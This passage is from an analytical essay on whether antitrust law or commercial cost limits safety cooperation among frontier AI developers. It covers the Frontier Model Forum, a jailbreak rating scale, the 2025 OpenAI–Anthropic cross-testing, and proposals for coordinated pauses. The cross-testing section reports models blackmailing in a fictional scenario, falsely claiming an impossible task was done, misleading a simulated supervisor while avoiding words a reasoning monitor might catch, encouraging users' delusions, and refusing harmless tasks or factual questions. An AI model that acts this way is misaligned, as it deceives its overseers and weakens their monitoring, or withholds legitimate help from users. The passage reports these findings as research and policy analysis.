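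Antitrust law gives trade associations no special treatment. The engineers who lost their antitrust case in 1978 also acted through an association, and a court could treat a rule the Forum's members adopted as an agreement among them.

The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member. The four founders and several philanthropies also paid for the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. One grant supported a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. These sums are tiny for companies of this size, so membership is little evidence of how much they would give up for safety.

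The Forum does not lobby, though it answers government requests for comment and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Antitrust risk is a poor explanation for this policy, since jointly asking Congress for a law is among the legally safest things competitors can do. The members may prefer to lobby separately, or they may think officials will trust the Forum's technical advice more if it doesn't also lobby them.

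### What the workstreams have published

The Forum has five workstreams. The table sorts the main titles on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page by subject.

| Workstream | Concern | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Bio | Models that help people make biological weapons | Types of safety test (December 2024); which test results to make public (March 2025); when a model may need stronger safeguards (May 2025); ways to limit misuse (July 2025); AI agents and biological tools (July 2026) |
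| AI-Cyber | Models that help people hack, or defend against hackers | AI for cyber defence (November 2024); managing advanced cyber risks (February 2026) |
| AI-Nuclear | Nuclear security | One research update (January 2026) |
| AI Security | Theft of models and tampering with them | Basic security practices (July 2024); security practices for AI agents (June 2026) |
| Frontier Frameworks | Each company's own rules for severe risks | What the rules should contain (November 2024); thresholds (February 2025); four technical reports on testing, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment (April to August 2025) |

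The biology workstream has come closest to a common limit. Its May 2025 brief describes an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological skills may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. But the annual report calls the brief's advice on applying the threshold "initial guidance", a description that does not require members to follow it.

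The cyber workstream has since produced a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the scale as preliminary and invites comments until 21 December 2026. An assessor scores each jailbreak on how much hacking ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

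Each score runs from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the score for hacking ability matters most. A jailbreak gets zero if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, and three if the model then performs about as well as one without safeguards. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The announcement mentions no duty to fix a critical flaw by a certain date or to hold back the model, so companies would measure the danger the same way but still decide alone how to respond.

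### How the information-sharing agreement works

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most capable models. The Forum's list of publications does not include the agreement. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes it most fully and, together with the Forum's other accounts, implies a four-step process.

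1. A member checks that its information fits one of three categories. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that somebody could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data. *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and can include who is behind them and what methods they use. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, or acting without human control.

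2. The member decides whether to share. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as something that enables companies to share, with no mention of a duty to do so.

3. The information goes through the Forum's confidential channel, and only other members may receive it. The Forum says that its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it gives few details of how they work.

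4. The recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety and security. They can improve their detection of attacks, for example, or design safety tests and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They can also generate artificial training examples to close a known safety gap in a model.

The limits on use resemble ancillary restraints, because without them a company would hesitate to tell a rival how its safeguards fail. They would also help a lawyer argue that the exchange concerns safety, not sales. But some permitted uses come close to ordinary product development, because customers also want models that are hard to attack. A careful lawyer would ask who decides whether a new training method serves only safety.

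Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive category because a company that warns its rivals about a new model's capabilities involving pathogens may also reveal what it is about to sell. It is unclear from the Forum's descriptions whether members share such findings before a model's release. If they do, their lawyers have already approved a legally and commercially sensitive exchange. If they share findings only about released models, they reveal much less, since rivals can test those models themselves.

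### What members say they have exchanged

Before the agreement, the Forum tried out briefings on material its members had published anyway. It notified researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the first account of what happened under the agreement. It states that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, and lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. Members also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on dual-use prompts, questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. The brief published in May described the first year's results as "promising" and credited the exchange with concrete improvements in safety and security across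 member companies.

All of this is the Forum's own account, and it contains no numbers. An outsider can't tell how many reports members sent, whether all six sent any, or which improvement followed from which report. None of the examples in the update is clearly a warning about a dangerous new capability, the most sensitive kind of information that the agreement allows members to share. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found that details of the agreement's implementation and use "are unclear", and the later accounts clarify them only partly.

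Some indirect evidence suggests that members find the exchange useful. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments, and companies would have little reason to expand an exchange they did not find useful. But the exchange takes few resources to continue and makes its members look responsible, so they might keep it going even if it weren't useful.

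### Whether the agreement fits antitrust risk or commercial cost

Since both explanations predict that developers will share threat data, the existence of the agreement does nothing to separate them.

The lack of a duty to share is more informative. Antitrust risk depends mainly on what competitors tell each other, so requiring members to report serious flaws would be only slightly riskier than allowing it. But a requirement would burden companies more, because they could no longer keep embarrassing or commercially useful discoveries to themselves. The voluntary design therefore fits the commercial explanation somewhat better than the antitrust one.

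Other legal risks could also explain it. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, where companies must notify an authority after something goes wrong, according to slides it showed at a US government workshop in May 2026. The brief warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers such duties. A company might fear a regulator's questions about a flaw even if it had no antitrust worries.

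### What the workstreams leave out

The Forum has published no process for members to exchange release plans. A plaintiff could use such an exchange as evidence of an agreement on timing, and a rival that learned of a planned launch could bring its own forward. The closest the Forum comes to addressing release timing is in its entry requirements. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it has safety reviews and that these may lead it to delay or suspend a model. Each company still decides for itself when a review justifies doing so.

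In May 2024, the Forum published a brief on measuring training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Agreeing on how to measure compute costs members little and carries little legal risk, but agreeing on a cap would be expensive and carry high legal risk. Members could also tell each other how much compute they plan to use. This would be less risky than a cap, but it would reveal their investment plans, which creates both legal and commercial problems. An independent accountant could collect the figures and publish only the total, though with six members, each might still guess a good deal about the others.

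Thresholds are a more useful case because lawyers evidently allow members to discuss them. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page lists common approaches to capability and risk thresholds among its aims. But the Forum has no binding threshold that would stop a member from releasing a model. Such a threshold would create legal risk and cost members money, so either antitrust law or commercial interest could explain its absence.

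Members could make a milder commitment, such as running the same test before every release and publishing the score, while each remained free to release the model whatever the result. Like other measurement standards, this commitment would probably carry only modest antitrust risk, but a company could lose customers over a bad score. The Forum has announced no such commitment, which is some evidence for the commercial explanation. Members may also not yet agree on which tests are good enough, and the Forum still labels much of its work on testing preliminary.

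Three members of the Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now want to go further by creating a separate standards body. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI has confirmed the project, which grew out of a proposal by Hassabis. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal regulator. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but they went ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled.

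If the three companies launch this body without an antitrust exemption, they will take on more legal risk than the Forum's current work involves. How much more depends on what happens to a member that breaks the body's standards, which the companies have not made public. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel". Launching it without an exemption would be evidence against the idea that fear of antitrust law keeps developers from doing more than sharing threat data.

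### Twenty months from launch to signature

The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing from its first day, but it took 20 months to announce a signed agreement. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum explains that it spent "the past year" working with members' experts and counsel. Together, they defined what companies could share and set up the necessary legal protections.

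Antitrust law therefore probably caused some delay and extra drafting work, but it did not prevent the agreement. It can't account for the whole 20 months, because the Forum announced its executive director only in October 2023 and two of the six signatories joined ten months after the launch. During the year of legal work, counsel also had to protect trade secrets, and engineers had to help decide what was worth sharing. Antitrust law alone probably accounts for well under a year of the delay.

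The year of drafting suggests that lawyers can reduce antitrust risk by limiting an agreement's subject, recipients and permitted uses. This works well for threat data, because a narrow agreement can still be useful. It works less well for a joint pause, which limits output however narrowly lawyers draft it.

The delay also gives the antitrust explanation some support. If sharing threat data needed up to a year of legal work despite the assurance federal enforcers gave in 2014, the same lawyers might take far longer over anything riskier. But a lack of urgency among the companies could also explain the delay.

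### Whether lawyers narrowed what members share

It is also possible that the members could sign only because counsel had first removed the riskier parts. If so, antitrust law both delayed the agreement and determined what the companies could cooperate on.

The Forum calls the scope "deliberately narrow", but gives a practical reason. A short list of subjects brings together the teams that work on them and spares everyone irrelevant material. The same brief also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability", and that unclear law makes the problem worse. It does not rank these legal and commercial obstacles. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that uncertainty about antitrust guidance limits what the companies share about signs that rivals are copying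 a model.

The best evidence of what narrowed the agreement would be an early draft with the comments that led to changes. Suppose the safety teams had proposed sharing test results on unreleased models. The comments could show whether counsel deleted this for antitrust reasons, because it came too close to coordinating releases, or product managers deleted it for commercial reasons, because it would help a rival catch up. The Forum's internal antitrust rules would be less useful, since a list of forbidden subjects doesn't show that anyone wanted to discuss them.

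Such a draft may never become public, because US law generally protects confidential legal advice from disclosure, even in a lawsuit. A change in government guidance could provide other evidence. If enforcers made clear that competitors may share more, and the members then added to their three categories, their lawyers had probably been holding them back. If the members still had the same three categories a year or two later, the lawyers were probably not the main reason for the narrow scope.

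## Rival companies testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. This went further than the Forum's exchange of threat data, because each company let a rival look for faults in its products and report them publicly. No other exercise of this kind between leading developers is publicly known.

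### What each company tested

Each company tested only released models, using the other's public API, the interface outside programmers pay to use. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models and block dangerous requests, because the tests would otherwise have measured the filters instead of the models.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
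| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts, scheming | Help with misuse, sycophancy, needless refusals, whistleblowing, blackmail, hidden sabotage |
| Main method | Fixed sets of prompts and 13 simulated tasks | An AI agent that played the user in long conversations, with Claude scoring the results |
| Least flattering result for the rival | Refused up to 70% of factual questions | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests |

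Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

### What they found

The 70% figure comes from OpenAI (2025), which asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. On one set of short questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions, and both Claude models refused a third of the history questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but also made up more answers. When the Claude models answered the short questions, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's, so they made fewer errors mainly because they answered fewer questions.

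Anthropic looked at a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that o3 did this most often, in about 4% of conversations, while Sonnet 4 did it in less than 1%. The scenarios were deliberately extreme and many involved computer security, so the figures don't contradict OpenAI's.

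The most serious findings concerned misuse. In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were especially willing to help with harmful requests when their setup instructions encouraged it. These included requests for homemade bomb recipes and advice on attacking sporting events, and asking directly was usually enough. Opus 4 helped with many of the same requests but resisted more. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious, although o3 did no better than the Claude models when Anthropic repeated the exercise with a second testing agent.

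Every model showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, though o3 showed less than the others. In the worst cases, a model questioned a simulated user's delusions at first but began to encourage them a few turns later. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues give average scores for misuse and sycophancy but warn that the absolute values mean little, because they depend on which scenarios the agent happened to try. In a separate test with a fictional blackmail plot, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

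OpenAI's jailbreak and scheming tests showed less clear differences between the companies' models. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and attributed most of the gap to errors by their automatic grader. For the scheming test, OpenAI ran each of 13 tasks 100 times. One task was an impossible programming job, which tested whether a model would falsely claim to have finished it. Across the scheming tasks, the two companies' models scored almost the same.

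### The limits both companies gave

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. The scenarios were artificial and difficult by design, and each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. Some models' reasoning also included statements that they seemed to be in a test, which may have changed their behavior.

To some extent, each company's tests were biased against its own models. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. But Anthropic's software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. It made them use tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's usual method, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with its software, and any test that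 required reading a model's private reasoning.

The criticism probably did little harm to either company. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, and said in its report that the new model improved on several of the faults Anthropic found. Anthropic likewise reported progress in Claude Opus 4.1.

### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API after the tests but before the results were published. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's engineers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model.

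OpenAI replied that comparing rival systems is standard in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Safety testing is hard to separate from product research, since a company could use the same comparison on sensitive subjects for either.

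It is unclear whether Anthropic promised to let OpenAI keep its access for safety testing. Crouse writes that OpenAI could keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic would continue to allow such access in general and did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. Both articles rely on the same WIRED report. The joint exercise didn't depend on continued access because the companies had already finished testing, and they published as planned despite the dispute.

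Antitrust law does not explain Anthropic's decision. Anthropic acted alone, so Section 1 does not apply, and refusing to supply a competitor can itself lead to an antitrust complaint. The company gave commercial reasons. In June it had cut most of the access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing power and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

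### The second round that nobody has announced

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models again in 2026. The Information first reported the talks in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

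Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* describe the talks as ongoing. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies dropped the deal after reaching the contracts stage. The word "neared" in the original headline fits Ehsan's version better. No signed agreement or second set of results is publicly known.

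There is also no public sign that the exercise has spread to other developers. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). That work does not necessarily involve testing each other's models.

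The reported terms would make sense for both antitrust and commercial reasons. Leaving out unreleased models reduces the antitrust risk and also protects a developer's lead. The promise not to keep data seems more commercial, because a developer could otherwise use a rival's answers to train its own model. Mint suggests that the arrangement could attract scrutiny over competition, but it names no official or lawyer who had raised the concern.

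### A shared norm without a contract

Researchers at rival companies have also endorsed a technical norm without their employers signing anything. Many recent models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor this reasoning. Twenty-four of the paper's 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Amazon.

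People can read the written steps and look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers could lose this ability if they change what they reward in training and the text no longer shows what the model is doing. They could also lose it by adopting designs in which the model reasons in internal numbers instead of words.

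OpenAI's tests of Claude gave an early example of how hard it can be to monitor a model's reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote that explicitly in its reasoning, but Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even when it went on to mislead its simulated supervisor.

The paper carried very little antitrust risk because it made a recommendation that any company could follow or ignore. A company doesn't need its rivals' consent to keep its own model's reasoning readable. If the five companies had instead promised each other never to sell a model with hidden reasoning, they would have restricted what customers could buy.

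The norm was also easy to endorse, but following it could put a company at a disadvantage if models with hidden reasoning turn out to be faster or more capable. Antitrust law would not stop a company from following the norm on its own, so abandoning it then would be fairly good evidence for the commercial explanation. A possible example appeared in September 2026. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI says that this was not intentional and denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra is an example of a company drifting away from the norm without deciding to, which is weaker evidence for the commercial explanation than a deliberate trade of safety for performance.

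### Why cross-lab testing has stayed rare

The 2025 exercise carried little antitrust risk. The companies tested products already on sale, exchanged no plans for future ones, and published information that could help customers choose between them. They did show each other their results before publication, and a plaintiff could allege that they had agreed to soften the criticism. Bowman and colleagues say that the purpose was to avoid misunderstandings, and both reports contain findings unfavorable to the company whose models were tested.

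Companies that were still worried could have sought protection under the 1993 research statute. Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for why there was no second round, at least for tests of released models.

Effort is a better explanation for why these tests are rare. In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. OpenAI, by contrast, found the tests "overall straightforward to run", though it thought common software and standards would make future rounds easier. Anthropic's report has eight authors, a small team for a company of its size, but few people can do this work.

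The earlier inequality needs another term to allow for this. Let *E* be the staff time and other effort that a joint test takes. A company takes part when

*B* > *L* + *C* + *E*.

If *L* is close to zero, a company that declines must think the benefit, *B*, is less than the commercial cost, *C*, and the effort combined. The absence of a second round doesn't show whether commercial cost or effort matters more. The access dispute suggests that *C* is more than trivial, since Anthropic cut off a paying customer to keep a competitor from using Claude to build its own products.

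Joint testing may also have become less useful, because companies have other ways to get outside testing. Government institutes test models too, and Anthropic has published several of its own tests for anyone to use, which Bowman and colleagues consider easier to scale than joint exercises. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs, none of which a rival gets through API access. On this reading, the companies didn't repeat the exercise because they no longer needed to, and antitrust risk and commercial cost had little to do with it.

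This explains only part of the record. OpenAI announced the four agreements only after the White House Accord of September 2026, so they can't explain the year before, though Apollo and others were already doing some outside testing then. The two companies also wouldn't have brought in lawyers to negotiate a new deal in 2026 if they had thought outside evaluators made it pointless.

Outside evaluators are also an imperfect substitute. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them and the companies they assess, along with possible conflicts of interest. A rival developer depends less on the tested company's goodwill and has a strong reason to look hard for faults, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them. If a company prefers an outside evaluator because the evaluator won't build a competing model, then it avoids testing with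 rivals partly for commercial reasons.

The negotiators' reasons would help settle this if they became public. If antitrust counsel had blocked a deal that covered only released models and let neither side keep any data, that would be strong evidence that fear of the law can stop even very safe cooperation. If the companies had instead argued over what each could learn from the other's answers, that would support the commercial explanation. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because a developer could fix the faults before anyone used the model. The reported deal excluded unreleased models, but either the lawyers or the product teams could have insisted on that.

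## Joint pauses, compute caps and shared release dates

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's released models, but no rival developers have publicly agreed to limit what they train or when they release it, whether through a joint pause, a compute cap or shared release dates. Joint pauses have had public advocates since 2023 and compute caps have gained some recently, but hardly anyone has asked for shared release dates. Lawyers can't have blocked an agreement that nobody proposed, so what we can infer from the absence of each kind of agreement depends partly on whether people had called for it.

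### Calls for a joint pause

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made an early promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) before it did. OpenAI worried that the last stretch of development would become a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

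OpenAI made this promise alone, so publishing it created little antitrust risk. Keeping it would create a lot, because the case-by-case agreement would be a contract under which one leading developer stops competing with another. OpenAI would also be giving up a very large business, whereas in 2018 it was a research non-profit with no product to sell. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and it has not publicly named one that is.

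The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and governments were to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly.

The usual explanation for why no company paused is fear of falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues instead that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei has an interest in making this argument, since Anthropic did not pause. But if he believed it at the time, he saw almost no benefit, *B*, in pausing, and Anthropic would have carried on even if a pause had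 been legal and had no drawbacks.

By June 2026, Anthropic saw more benefit in a joint slowdown and offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Its research arm wrote that it would be good for the world to have that option. It argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses the June statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

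Even a conditional offer carries some legal risk. An offer that no rival accepts can't violate Section 1, which requires an agreement, but the FTC has used a separate law on unfair competition against companies that invite rivals to collude. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had used a public call with investors to set out the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the theory. Anthropic's lawyers would probably know the case, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic was writing about safety, not prices.

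In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They did not ask for a pause. The letter carried almost no antitrust risk, because people may petition their government, and it required nothing of the employers. But it shows that many employees see a benefit in being able to slow down.

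Amodei (2026) has since called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he still wants it to slow down. He gives three reasons, none of them about antitrust law: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the point about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves out China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, resuming only if the talks failed.

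If Amodei means what he writes, an antitrust exemption would not persuade him to join a full pause among American companies. This counts against the idea that antitrust law explains why there has been no pause. Antitrust law could still explain why companies have not agreed on a slower pace, which he does want.

### How an evaluation-based pause would work

Most of these calls leave out what would start or end a pause. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, gives the most developed answer, a scheme with five steps. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published the paper in September 2023.

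1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws to attack or helping to design biological weapons.

2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and keeps it off the market. The developer does the same with similar models, stops publishing related research, and restricts access to similar models already in use. It can't restrict a model whose weights anyone can download, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

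3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. The news can come from the developer, from a public announcement or through a third party.

4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.

5. Work resumes once a model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

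The pause therefore depends on a test result, not a date, and should happen rarely. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Both definitions would have large commercial consequences. One company's failed test would stop the whole industry if similarity were defined broadly, while rivals could continue after small design changes if it were defined narrowly.

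In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Support for developers scrutinising each other was weaker, at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents who worked at the developers supported this scrutiny more than academics did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table also shows the legal exposure of each version, mostly using Felstead's grades, and what a company would give up under it.

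| Version | How it works | Who checks | Antitrust risk | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish test results and face public pressure to pause | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low, because each company decides alone | High for a company that pauses alone |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | The other developers, with contractual penalties | Highest, with possible per se treatment | Lower if every close rival signs |
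| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, which starts and ends pauses | The auditor | High, but easier to defend | Lower if every close rival signs, though the auditor gains great power |
| Legal requirement | A statute obliges developers to test and pause | A regulator | Very low, because companies are obeying the law | Shared by every developer the law covers |

### Why a pause that works is hard to defend

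The parts that make this scheme work would also help to prove an agreement, as with any effective pause. In the third step, telling another developer about a failed test creates a record of rivals discussing products they will hold back. If the developers vote on when to resume, competitors are jointly deciding when supply returns to the market. Alaga and Schuett themselves warn that such a vote may raise antitrust concerns.

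The mutual auditor version tries to avoid this problem by having each developer sign only with the auditor, so no contract exists between rivals. Alaga and Schuett imagine that these separate agreements would avoid the antitrust problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. They consider this version close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership.

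American case law suggests that separate contracts with a common auditor would give developers less antitrust protection than hoped. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement among the distributors, because each went along with the plan knowing that it depended on the others. Developers that sign with a common auditor would also know that their plan depended on the others. Felstead also points out that one company's failed evaluation would still suppress another company's output.

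An auditor's one real advantage in court is that it has no product to sell. It could show that each pause followed from a published test and that nobody had used the scheme to protect profits. A judge applying the rule of reason might give this some weight, but it wouldn't matter under the per se rule.

Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid both versions. Alaga and Schuett expect a pause could cost a company millions or even billions of dollars, and they doubt developers would sign a binding contract. A company that is behind might want to trigger a pause so it can catch up. Rivals would also have to trust the same auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. The American Conservative objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from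 AI companies, but OpenAI or SpaceXAI might still hesitate to let it stop their training runs.

### What a three-month delay would cost

A rough calculation shows how much the commercial cost depends on what rivals do. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a developer has annualized revenue of $60 billion, or $5 billion a month, and is about to launch a new model. The numbers are invented, and the losses scale with revenue. The calculation uses four assumptions.

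- The older models stay on sale during the delay.
- The new model would add 20% to revenue, or $1 billion a month, even if rivals launched new models too.
- If rivals launch on time, customers worth another 4% of the developer's current revenue leave in each month of delay.
- Once the new model is out, these customers come back at an even rate over a year.

The postponed sales come to 3 × $1 billion = $3 billion. Customers who leave cost the developer $0.2 billion in the first month, $0.4 billion in the second and $0.6 billion in the third, or $1.2 billion in all. Over the next year the monthly loss shrinks from $0.6 billion to nothing, an average of $0.3 billion, which adds $3.6 billion. A developer that delays alone therefore loses

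$3.0 billion + $1.2 billion + $3.6 billion = $7.8 billion.

If rivals delay too, most of those customers have nowhere better to go. Let *s* be the fraction of the departing business that developers outside the pause can still win. The loss is then

$3.0 billion + *s* × $4.8 billion.

| Who delays by three months | *s* | Loss | Share of a year's revenue at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 1 | $7.8 billion | 13% |
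| Most rivals, while outsiders win a third of the departing business | 1/3 | $4.6 billion | 8% |
| Every developer | 0 | $3.0 billion | 5% |

Leaving antitrust risk aside, a company that values the safety benefit at $5 billion would not pause alone but would join a pause that included all or most of its rivals. This weakens the simplest form of the commercial explanation, which is that the companies did not pause alone in 2023, so they would not pause together either.

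The calculation counts only lost customers, but a developer that falls behind can also lose investors and researchers to its rivals, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. A joint pause would prevent most of the losses that come from falling behind competitors.

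A joint pause could still be very expensive. The calculation assumes that only one launch slips. Suppose instead that the developer's revenue would have doubled over the year, and that the pause freezes it for three months before growth resumes at the same rate. The year's revenue then falls from about $87 billion to about $74 billion, a loss of $13 billion even if no customers leave for a rival. But the calculation also ignores the money a pause saves on training.

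The value of *s* may also be well above zero. Amodei's November essay puts American developers rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A three-month pause without China would use up a quarter to a half of that lead.

The low cost of a joint pause also depends on everyone keeping to it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if keeping it would violate antitrust law. If the pause were illegal, courts would probably not enforce its penalties, and each company would again have to worry that the others would restart early. A company that expected this would face a loss closer to $7.8 billion than to $3 billion. If it then refused to join, its reasons would look commercial to outsiders, even though the law had caused much of the cost. An exemption that made the contract enforceable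 could reduce both *C* and *L*, which the earlier inequality treated as separate.

### Caps on compute and AI-driven research

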